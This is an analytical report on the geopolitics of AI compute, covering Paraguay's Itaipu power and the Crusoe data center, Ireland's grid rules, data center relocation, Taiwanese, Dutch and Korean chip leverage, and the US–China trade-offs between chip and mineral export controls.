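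The treaty limits Paraguay to one foreign customer for the power. A data center in Paraguay gives the country another way to sell it, because electricity used there counts as domestic consumption.

| Use of Paraguay's surplus | Does the treaty allow it now? |
|---|---|
| Sale to Brazil on the existing terms | Yes |
| Direct sale in Brazil's electricity market | Only within the existing rules, which Paraguay wants to change |
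| Direct sale to a third country | No |
| Supply to a data center in Paraguay | Yes, without Brazil's consent |

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, US secretary of state Marco Rubio said Paraguay couldn't put its surplus electricity "in a tank and ship it overseas", so someone smart would open an AI facility there, according to C3 Newsmag. He also said the deal with Brazil had expired and the power would no longer go there. That was an exaggeration, since Brazil was still buying it. LatinNews' *PARAGUAY-BRAZIL* (2025) interpreted his remark as a jab at Brazil during delicate talks.

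A month earlier, RAND's *Digital Dams* (2025) had proposed a different bargain, in which the United States would offer Brazil advanced chip technology in return for renewable power. The United States instead promoted a project in Paraguay. In October 2026, around the time of a visit by Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau, the State Department announced that the American company Crusoe and the Paraguayan developer Araico would build an AI data center powered by Itaipu. ABC Color's *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos* (2026) reports that Crusoe plans to have its first computing capacity there by mid-2027. Telecompaper's *Crusoe to build first AI cloud facility in Paraguay with Araico* reports that the company expects to serve American cloud customers as well as the region.

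Paraguay had already found another partner in Taiwan. In May 2026, Peña and Taiwanese President William Lai announced a jointly owned AI hub that would combine Taiwanese chips with Paraguayan electricity, as The Rio Times' *Paraguay and Taiwan Strike 50/50 Deal on AI Megahub* (2026) reports. Paraguay is the only South American country that has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

### What the data center is worth to each side

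Paraguay's state electricity company, ANDE, will supply an AI campus with up to 286 megawatts for 15 years at $48.91 per megawatt-hour, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay AI Hub Gets 286 MW Power Contract* (2026). Ríos (2026) reports in *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* that the country's industry minister gave a starting price of $48 for the Crusoe project, rising each year by 2.5% or the American inflation rate. The similar prices suggest that both accounts describe the same contract. ANDE's president didn't answer questions about it, according to Bogarín (2026) in *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA*.

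At full use, 286 megawatts would bring ANDE about $123 million a year. The price is about a third below the American price in the Carnegie model. In that model, a discount of this size would add roughly $150 million to the value of a 100-megawatt site, less than the site would lose from a three-month delay. Crusoe's timetable is probably a bigger attraction than the price, since it allows eight months from announcement to first computing, while the average American project takes two years.

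The data center only slightly improves Paraguay's outside option in its talks with Brazil. The contract covers about 4% of Paraguay's half of Itaipu's 14,000-megawatt capacity. Paraguay would need many more projects of this size before Brazil noticed a serious loss.

Brazil also has good alternatives in its plentiful wind, solar and other power. Fantin reports that replacing Itaipu's electricity could lower Brazilian bills, because the dam's power now costs more than the market price. This is hard to reconcile with Paraguay's complaint that it sells its surplus too cheaply, unless much of what Brazilians pay never reaches Paraguay as payment for that surplus. Consumer groups in Brazil complain that Itaipu's spending on sponsorships raises the cost of its electricity.

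Brazil hasn't announced any concession in response to the data center. The presidents didn't discuss Annex C at a regional summit in mid-2026 (Bogarín 2026, *Itaipú*). Negotiators are due to meet in Brasilia on December 16 (5Días, *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan fecha clave para negociar el Anexo C*). Pedro Ferreira, a former head of ANDE, thinks Brazil's Congress would reject any agreement they reach, because opponents of President Lula gained seats in October's election (Bogarín, *Itaipú: con el avance bolsonarista en el Congreso*).

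Paraguay may also regret the contract. Fantin reports that experts expect the country to use its whole share of Itaipu by 2030. A 15-year contract starting in 2027 would run until about 2042, so the data center could compete with Paraguayan homes and factories for power for about twelve years. *Acuerdo entre empresa estadounidense y la Itaipú* (Ríos, 2026) reports that ANDE's workers have already questioned the special price and asked what the country gets from the deal.

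The United States gains computing capacity without persuading Brazil to share its electricity. The US chip rule from November adds to Paraguay's appeal. A Brazilian company now needs a licence to import advanced AI chips into Brazil, while Crusoe can send them to neighbouring Paraguay without one, as long as it doesn't rent too much compute to Chinese companies.

### How Ireland rations grid connections

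A state that is short of power can decide which customers get it. Ireland, where data centers used 22% of the electricity in 2024, does this through its connection rules. According to Marciniak, the grid companies must consider whether a proposed site is in a congested part of the network. The data center must develop new renewable supply and match its maximum demand with generation or storage.

A 100-megawatt data center near Dublin would need 100 megawatts of its own generators or batteries. This capacity is meant to prevent shortages when demand is highest. A data center could use an acceptable amount of electricity over a year and still cause a shortage on a windless winter evening.

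The rules also make operators pay for capacity that other customers might otherwise have to fund. An official study in the US state of Virginia found that data centers were covering the cost of serving them. But it estimated that the power plants and lines needed for future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill, and that the state would become more exposed to the price of imported electricity.

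Ireland may find it harder to avoid dependence on its neighbours. If operators meet the requirement with gas generators, they will need more gas, and Ireland gets most of its gas by pipeline from Britain. They could use batteries instead, but batteries only store electricity that has already been generated. The rules protect Ireland better against sudden peaks on the grid than against a fuel shortage.

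No other government has a formal say in Ireland's rules, although American cloud companies bear much of the cost. Those companies can respond by building data centers in another country, which spares the Irish grid but moves the demand for electricity there.

### Moving the computing to the power

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) models what would happen if companies did this on a large scale. The study combines estimated construction costs for data centers in more than 4,000 regions with maps of power lines, gas pipelines, fibre-optic cables, water and land. Its model places the data centers the world will need by 2030 wherever they cost least to build and run, with a penalty for any still waiting for power. The study runs the model for four rates of data center growth and nine climate policies.

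In the first scenario, companies keep building in the usual places. In the regions with the longest connection delays, construction costs are 40–54% higher than elsewhere and electricity costs are 13–33% higher. Much of the extra construction cost comes from generating power on site. Even after this spending, 10–15% of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030.

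The construction figure leaves out chips and servers, which make up about 80% of the cost of a finished AI data center. A 40–54% increase in the other 20% would raise the total by only 8–11%, though that is still a lot of money. The electricity figure also has exceptions, since some regions with delays in the United States, China and Norway can have cheaper power than regions without them.

In the model, moving the computing gets more than 95% of the delayed capacity running by 2030. If data centers grow slowly, it also cuts average construction costs from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, which would save about $810 million on a 100-megawatt site. But Qu and colleagues are comparing this with sites that generate their own power, so a company that could get a grid connection would save less.

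Most computing can be done far from its users. Qu and colleagues assume that only 5% of it, such as the control of robots, has to stay nearby. For most services they require a response within a tenth of a second, which by their formula allows a distance of about 7,900 kilometres. Crusoe's site at Itaipu, roughly 7,600 kilometres from New York, would be just within that limit. Halving the permitted response time leaves only about 3% more of the delayed capacity without power.

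### Who would receive the data centers

Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity would come from the United States and Europe. Canada would receive 47% of it if growth is slow and 29% if growth is fast, when good sites become scarcer. Canada would then have leverage over the United States through the data centers it hosts as well as the electricity it exports. A province could raise the price of power for data centers that serve Americans, and the companies couldn't simply buy from another grid, as New England can. They could move their chips only if they had another site with available power.

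Norway would receive about 18% of the relocated capacity in the slow-growth case, more than any other European country. It already sells electricity to its neighbours through undersea cables, so it would have to choose how much to export and how much to use at home for computing. A data center could bring in more money per unit of electricity than exports, but much of that money would go to the foreign company that owned the chips. Using more electricity at home would also leave less for Norway's neighbours to buy.

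This choice would be harder than the study makes it look. In the model, more than 60% of the new Nordic data center capacity generates its own electricity, so it doesn't take power from existing customers. But it does need land and windy sites that could have supplied electricity for homes or export. A Norwegian government would have to explain to voters why a foreign data center should get those sites.

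If data centers grow quickly, the Nordic countries run short of suitable sites and much of Europe's remaining demand moves to the Middle East. Carbon emissions from new data centers fall by 38% worldwide but rise by 29 million tonnes a year in the Middle East and North Africa. The countries that use the computing would report lower emissions, while the countries that host the data centers would report higher ones. Qu and colleagues don't include any compensation for the hosts.

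They also leave out energy security. The Arabian Peninsula is one of their preferred locations, even though Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Their model excludes places where investors would struggle to recover their money, but a risk premium on a loan doesn't protect a data center from attack. The model also doesn't consider that a host country might cut the power during a dispute.

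Data law could limit relocation just as much. A European ministry, for example, couldn't easily send citizens' health records to Abu Dhabi. Qu and colleagues accept that their results depend on governments removing barriers to the flow of data, and they don't model export controls on chips. Training AI models on data that can legally leave the country seems the best candidate for relocation. For most other work, a company would need consent from both the host country and the country whose data it handled, and sometimes an American chip licence.

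## How do chipmaking states use their position?

Companies that need Taiwan's fabs, ASML's machines or South Korea's memory mostly can't buy from anyone else, whereas Ontario's American customers can buy most of their electricity elsewhere. Despite this leverage, the governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea spend much of their effort limiting what they have to give the United States, which also supplies things they need, from weapons to machine parts.

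### Taiwan's silicon shield

China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. Many people believe that the island's fabs help prevent this, an idea that the journalist Craig Addison called the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The argument is that China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips its own industry needs, and that the United States would help defend Taiwan because American companies need the same fabs. Taiwan now makes almost 90% of advanced chips, according to Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun in Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026).

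The claim that fear of losing Taiwan's chips deters China from war has become weaker for AI chips. American export rules already keep most of the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, so a war would cut off little that Chinese AI developers can still get. American companies would lose far more if Taiwan's fabs stopped, because most of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about the AI race might even see some advantage in a shutdown.

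Chinese makers of phones, cars and computers still buy many Taiwanese chips. But in a war China would also lose lives, trade and probably access to foreign finance, and these losses seem much more likely to deter it than a chip shortage. China did not invade Taiwan in the decades before TSMC opened in 1987 either, so the long peace alone is not evidence that fabs prevent war.

An invader would gain little by capturing the fabs, because they need spare parts, software and servicing from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, which would presumably stop providing them. This removes one motive for an invasion, but it also means that China could destroy the fabs without losing much that it could use.

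The United States can respond to its dependence on Taiwan either by defending the island or by getting the chips made elsewhere. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Taiwan move half its chip production to the United States in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee", according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). Taiwan would have given up part of what makes it valuable to Washington in return for a promise that a later president could break once the fabs had moved.

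The shield therefore seems plausible as one reason for the United States to care about Taiwan, but weak as a restraint on China.

### Fuel for the fabs

Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Nearly half of its electricity comes from gas, which arrives by ship, and the island stores only about eleven days' supply. Coal stocks last a month or more. TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and a power failure can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in a fab.

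China could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any fabs, by turning back gas tankers for a few weeks. It could also call the operation a customs inspection, which would make it harder for other governments to treat it as an act of war.

The war in the Gulf cut off the Qatari cargoes that had supplied roughly 30% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG), yet there is no sign that Taiwan's fabs had to shut. A blockade would be much worse because it would stop ships from every supplier at once.

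Taiwan plans to buy $44.4 billion of American LNG and crude oil between 2025 and 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The purchases would make Taiwan less dependent on the Persian Gulf, and China might hesitate to stop American cargoes. But changing suppliers won't make Taiwan's reserves last longer unless it also builds more storage tanks.

Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel also limits how it can use its chips. In a blockade, it would need the US Navy to get tankers through, so it can't credibly threaten to withhold chips from the United States.

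### The trade deal of January 2026

The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so their representative offices signed a trade and investment deal on January 15, 2026. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States would cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The previous rate was 20%, and the cut gave Taiwan the same rate as Japan and South Korea, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, Taiwan Clinch Deal to Cut Tariffs, Boost Chip Investment* (2026).

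The deal's chip terms could be worth more to Taiwan than the general tariff rate. The Trump administration has been preparing a broad tariff on semiconductors under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Under the deal, a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity during construction without paying that tariff. After construction, it could import up to 1.5 times the fab's capacity tariff-free.

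A company building a fab to process 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year during construction and 150,000 once the fab was running. If it then used the whole allowance and imported nothing more, 40% of the wafers it sold in the United States would be made there (100,000 of 250,000). Because the allowance shrinks when the fab opens, the company has a reason to start building another.

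Lutnick said in January that he wanted to move up to 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States, and warned that tariffs could rise sharply otherwise, according to SpaceDaily. He had proposed a "50-50" split the previous September. "I told the U.S. side very clearly -- that's impossible," Cheng said in February. She argued that Taiwan had built its network of suppliers and engineers over decades and couldn't simply move it, but that its companies could expand in America.

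Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Cheng described the American idea as producing half of the chips the United States needs, and said Taiwan would not agree to it. TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump predicted 40% to 60% of chipmaking would be in the United States by the end of his term. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* reports that on December 6 Lutnick spoke of supplying half of American consumption, up from less than 2% when Trump took office. Taiwan may find that easier to accept than giving up half its production, since it also sells to the rest of the world.

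The industry group SEMI expects world chip revenue to grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026). If that happens, Taiwanese companies could build a great deal in Arizona without closing anything at home, which would make a compromise easier.

### What has happened since the deal

In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which the Commerce Department credited to the January deal. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in 12 facilities there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Of that total, $165 billion predates the deal, so counting it toward Taiwan's $250 billion of new investment would overstate how much Taiwan has delivered.

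Taiwan has received less so far. The reciprocal tariffs lost their legal basis, so the promise to cap them became worth little. They were replaced by a temporary 10% tariff until July 24, followed by a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on a separate American investigation into whether Taiwan has too much manufacturing capacity. TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) cites an economic institute as saying that Taiwan still has some advantage over its competitors, which face higher rates.

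The chip quotas protect Taiwan from a tariff that the United States was still drafting in September. Cheng said in June that she wanted the quotas and exemptions settled before the tariff began, and that until then its start should be "the later the better", according to 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States wouldn't pay the tariff, while those that didn't build there should expect to. By then, the threat of the tariff had helped bring in large investment pledges without costing American chip buyers anything.

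Taiwan has been slow to keep some of its own promises. Tariff changes for American cars were stuck in July in the legislature, which the opposition controls, according to Shu (2026), *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains*. A divided legislature can help a negotiator, who can say that further concessions wouldn't pass, but it also gives Washington an excuse to delay.

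### Keeping the newest processes at home

Taiwan's government tries to protect the lead of its domestic fabs by limiting which manufacturing processes companies use abroad. Chipmakers label each generation of process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for finer circuits. Under a policy officials call N-2, overseas fabs should stay two generations behind the best process in Taiwan.

The policy has changed often. Until January 2025 the required gap was at least two generations. The economy ministry then said that TSMC was free to invest in 2-nanometre production in the United States, according to Taipei Times (2025). Two months later, TVBS News (2025) reported, another minister told legislators that the required gap was one generation, a rule called "N-1". Officials later went back to the two-generation rule, "N-2".

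TSMC's Arizona site has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024 and should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told the legislature on December 8, 2026 that this would comply with N-2, the rule that overseas plants must stay at least two generations behind Taiwan, because Taiwan would have moved on to 1.4 nanometres in the second half of 2027. He said each generation is about 0.7 times the size of the last, so 2 nanometres follows 3, and 1.4 follows 2. But TSMC had scheduled mass production at 1.4 nanometres for 2028, according to a July headline from Focus Taiwan. Wu may have meant trial production. On TSMC's schedule, Arizona could be only one generation behind for some months.

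Officials also seem to count generations differently from one another. Wu's deputy, Lin Fa-cheng, said TSMC could, for example, take a 1.6-nanometre process abroad once it had a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. By Wu's count, that is a gap of one generation at most.

Wu also admitted that N-2 isn't written into law, according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). The premier, Cho Jung-tai, called it a tacit understanding between government and industry. Liu Shu-pin, an opposition legislator, objected that without a legal basis or penalties, companies might leave if Taiwan became unstable.

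Taiwan amended its industrial law in April 2025 to require approval for some overseas investments that could harm national security. According to a legal note on SemiWiki, this requirement hadn't taken effect when the note was written because the ministry hadn't issued the detailed rules. The government could order a company to withdraw an investment, but the further fine for not complying would be at most NT$1 million (roughly $30,000), a negligible amount for a company planning to spend $265 billion.

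Taiwan's government has better ways to influence TSMC. It has a representative on the board, and most of the company's researchers are in Taiwan. Wu argues that TSMC would struggle to develop future processes anywhere else. An informal rule also lets the government allow TSMC's Arizona plants to advance a little faster when Washington insists, without publicly changing a law. The drawback is that Washington also knows the rule can be relaxed.

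### The threat against South Africa

In 2025 Taiwan tried using chips against South Africa, a much weaker opponent. South Africa, which has close ties with China, wanted Taiwan to move its representative office from the capital, Pretoria, to Johannesburg. In July it downgraded the office and renamed it a "commercial office". Taiwan blamed pressure from Beijing.

On September 23 Taiwan's economy ministry announced that companies would need approval to ship 47 products, including chips and memory, to South Africa. The ministry said South Africa's actions had endangered Taiwan's national security (Tseng and Thompson, 2025, *Taiwan announces tech export rules over South Africa office dispute*). According to Taipei Times (2025), this was the first time Taiwan had unilaterally imposed chip export controls on a country.

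The ministry put the measure on hold two days later, after South Africa said it wanted to talk. The controls would have started in late November, after a two-month notice period, but they never took effect. The ministry had not yet submitted the notice to the official gazette, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025).

Taiwan exported only about $4 million of the listed goods to South Africa in 2024. South Africa's car industry needs far more chips than that, but a Taiwanese official said it mostly gets them through global carmakers, not directly from Taiwan. To hurt that industry, Taiwan would have had to restrict chips passing through other countries, which would also have hurt German and Japanese carmakers.

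*Taiwan U-turns on chip export controls to South Africa* (African Business, 2025) mentions reports that the Taiwanese government feared the controls would damage confidence in TSMC. Customers accept depending on one island partly because they expect it to sell to everyone who is allowed to buy. China used the episode to accuse Taiwan of destabilising global supply chains.

The threat got South Africa to offer talks but didn't settle the dispute. In October 2026, South African members of parliament backed moving Taiwan's office to Johannesburg, according to The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026). In November the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, called the move non-negotiable, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. The office was still in Pretoria. Lamola explained that Taiwan owns the building and South Africa's constitution protects property, so owning the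 building seems to have helped Taiwan more than its chips did.

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said in November 2025 that chip controls remained "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). The threat might work better against a country that buys more chips directly from Taiwan, but Taiwan needs the support of most countries that do.

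### The Netherlands and ASML

The Netherlands has the most complete monopoly of the three, because only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which print the finest chip patterns. But the Dutch government hasn't been able to decide freely who gets them. In 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration, it let a licence to export an EUV machine to China lapse, and ASML has never delivered one there.

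Washington then turned to ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and can also make fairly advanced chips if a fab prints each layer several times. From September 2023 the Dutch government required licences for the best of these. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had already restricted under its own rules.

The United States could press the Netherlands to restrict exports by the Dutch company ASML because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. The United States claims legal control over some foreign products that depend on such parts. The Netherlands could refuse to cooperate, but Washington might then regulate ASML directly. By issuing its own export licences, the Netherlands at least decides individual cases and can consider Dutch interests. No one has announced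 any large American concession in return.

The gradual tightening also gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on whatever they could still buy. China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. Controls on maintenance and spare parts could affect China's current output much sooner than a ban on new sales would.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, another Dutch chip company, gave China an opportunity to apply pressure of its own. The company, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. The United States put Wingtech on its trade blacklist in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own.

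On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. He said he feared its technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the blacklist. The Dutch government denied acting on American orders.

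China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its chips to China for packaging and testing, so the ban stopped most finished products from reaching foreign customers. Honda cut production in North America within weeks. Carmakers can't easily replace even a cheap chip, because they have to test and approve each substitute.

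China began allowing exports again in November as part of its wider truce with the United States. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, calling this a gesture of goodwill. But Zhang remained suspended, and the company's two halves remained in dispute. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in October, saying it hadn't been paid, and the Chinese side looked for other suppliers.

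The Dutch government had legal power over the headquarters, while China had the packaging plant whose output customers needed within weeks. China therefore got the order suspended quickly, but it did not restore Wingtech's control of the company. The Dutch government also had limited influence over its own case, since Washington and Beijing negotiated the resumption of exports.

### South Korea's memory and its fabs in China

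South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix supply most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In the present shortage they could replace a customer they dropped, but the South Korean government has never openly threatened to make them drop one. South Korea faced similar pressure itself in 2019, when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it.

Samsung and SK hynix also have large memory fabs in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. These fabs need American machines and parts, which gives the United States leverage over them even though South Korea is an ally. Until 2025 both companies had standing permission to import the equipment. I-Connect007's *TSMC and South Korean Rivals Lose U.S. Fast-Track Export Privileges for China* (2025) reports that the United States then withdrew this permission from them and from TSMC's fab in Nanjing.

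Washington later gave the Korean companies permission for 2026, which let their fabs in China keep working, but the companies have to ask again every year. China could also create problems for them because it hosts the fabs.

South Korea's trade deal with the United States, completed in November 2025, includes $350 billion of investment: $200 billion in cash, capped at $20 billion a year to protect the Korean currency, and $150 billion for shipbuilding. The general tariff fell from 25% to 15%. The United States also assured South Korea that its terms under any American chip tariff would be no worse than those in a later deal with a country that trades at least as many chips, which could realistically only mean Taiwan.

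South Korea thus secured much of the benefit of Taiwan's bargaining two months before Taiwan finished negotiating. The value of the assurance depends on how Washington interprets it, because Taiwan's quotas reward companies for building fabs in America, and SK hynix makes all its memory chips in South Korea and China. A tariff on memory might not hurt the company much at present, because demand is so far above supply that American data center builders would probably pay most of it.

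### Does building fabs abroad use up a state's leverage?

The table compares what the three governments wanted with what they got.

| Negotiation | What the chipmaking state wanted | What it got | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and the United States | Lower tariffs, good terms for chips, newest processes at home | A 15% cap, now largely irrelevant; chip quotas with details still open | $250 billion of investment and as much in guarantees |
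| Taiwan and South Africa | Its office's old status and location | Talks; the office is still in Pretoria | Withdrawal of the chip controls |
| The Netherlands and the United States | Its own say over ASML's exports | Its own licensing system | Sales of ASML's best machines to China |
| The Netherlands and China | Nexperia's technology and production kept in Europe | Resumed exports of finished chips | Suspension of its order |
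| South Korea and the United States | Lower tariffs, equal terms for chips, working fabs in China | A 15% tariff, an assurance on chips, yearly permission for the fabs | $350 billion of investment |

Taiwan has the most to lose if fabs abroad weaken its bargaining position. Suppose the United States gets all its advanced chips from Taiwan and then builds enough fabs to make half of them at home. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, it would lose half its supply instead of all of it, so it would have less reason to make concessions, or take military risks, to keep them running. The American government can also tax and regulate TSMC's fabs in Arizona and limit their exports. Fabs abroad may make TSMC's customers safer, but they leave the Taiwanese government with less to bargain with.

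Planned fabs strengthen TSMC's position, because Washington has to keep the company willing to build them. The import quotas are also most generous during construction. TSMC has so far maintained its position by raising its planned US investment, from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and then to $265 billion sixteen months later. It can keep doing this while the market grows, though each finished fab makes the next promise a little less valuable.

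An Arizona fab also needs new processes from Taiwan every few years to avoid falling behind. If Taiwan can keep development and the first mass production at home, the United States will depend on it for the next generation of chips, even if it makes many of the current ones. This leverage works slowly, because withholding a new process would do little harm in the first year. It also depends on a rule that Taiwan hasn't put into law.

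Packaging could matter sooner, since AI chips made in Arizona have generally had to go back to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC's new plans include packaging plants in the United States, and in June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand packaging there, according to a Focus Taiwan headline. Once Arizona can both make and package AI chips in large numbers, Taiwan will have given up the fastest-acting part of its leverage.

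A state that keeps production at home can still be vulnerable to foreign pressure. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands and has no rival, yet the Dutch government has had little success resisting Washington because the machines need American parts. South Korea's fabs in China gave both the United States and China a way to pressure it.

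## How did chips and minerals become linked in US–China talks?

The United States and China can put pressure on each other as well as on smaller chipmaking states. American export rules keep the best AI chips out of China, and Chinese rules can restrict the gallium, germanium and rare earths that American manufacturers need. Each government cited national security when it introduced its controls. In autumn 2025 the two governments paused some of these controls in a single deal, and in November 2026 they extended most of the pauses on the same day.

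### Moves and replies

On October 7, 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and some of the machines used to make the chips. Most of these chips are made outside the United States, so BIS also claimed authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American software, technology or tools. According to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS acted because China could use the chips to design weapons, modernise its military and watch its citizens.

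China took nine months to respond with minerals, but its later replies came within days.

| American move | Chinese move | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Nine months |
| October 17, 2023: more chips and machines | October 20, 2023: licences for some graphite | Three days |
| December 2, 2024: high-bandwidth memory and more machines | December 3, 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | One day |
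| April 2, 2025: tariffs on most of the world | April 4, 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Two days |
| September 30, 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries | October 9, 2025: much wider rare earth controls | Nine days |

China's 2023 licensing rules for gallium and germanium exports may have been a response to the Netherlands as much as to the United States, since the Dutch government had announced its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines a few days earlier. China's December 2024 export ban was much more clearly a response to the United States, because it applied only to that country and came the day after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

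In April 2025 China responded to US tariffs, which had nothing to do with chips, by requiring licences to export rare earths. It also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American companies and organisations. The rare earth licences did far more damage than the gallium ban had, partly because exporters needed a licence whichever country they shipped to. American companies could get around a ban on sales to the United States by buying gallium through a third country, but European traders were now short of rare earths too. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, recounts that the licences disrupted supplies enough to threaten factory production in the United States and Europe.

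In September 2025, the US Affiliates Rule extended blacklist restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China replied in October with controls that went further than its earlier ones, requiring licences for some goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American tools. Chinese officials were to review applications for use in advanced chips case by case, so they could have decided which foreign chipmakers got the materials. China also added controls on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

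### The truce of 2025

President Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and agreed to suspend many of these measures for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised.

China would suspend its October controls for every country. It would also issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It promised to suspend the tariffs it had announced since March, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028.

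The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and some measures against Chinese shipping. It would also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and keep a larger increase on hold. Its restrictions on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines are not on the list of US commitments.

The clearest exchange was one export control for another. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule "in return for" China's delay of its October controls, according to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The suspension was a concession on technology, because the rule would have cut off many Chinese companies that weren't on the blacklist themselves. But the suspension didn't let China buy any chip the United States had already restricted.

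China had suspended some of its mineral rules without repealing them, and its officials still decided who received a licence. The White House overstated the change when it described China's general licences as the "de facto removal" of all the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. Firstpost noted at the time that the truce put measures on hold for a year, and Trump said the two countries would renegotiate it annually.

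The Affiliates Rule can change what companies do even while it is suspended. In *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients to spend the year preparing to screen their customers' owners, so that they would be ready when the rule took effect. A cautious exporter might start avoiding the affected Chinese companies long before then.

### Licensed chips that mostly didn't arrive

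In December 2025, about five weeks after the truce, Trump announced the H200 sales and their 25% fee for the US government. The H200 is an older chip, about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026.

Baker McKenzie, another law firm, explains how the government collects its share. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States after testing by an American laboratory. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and a presidential proclamation imposes a 25% tariff when they enter the US. The government probably requires this detour because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

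The rule also limits how much computing power Nvidia can send. For each approved chip, China's total can't exceed half of what American customers have received. Sellers must name remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. A Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence application.

Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. If each had bought the maximum, China would have gained about 750,000 chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, their computing power would have equaled more than a third of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

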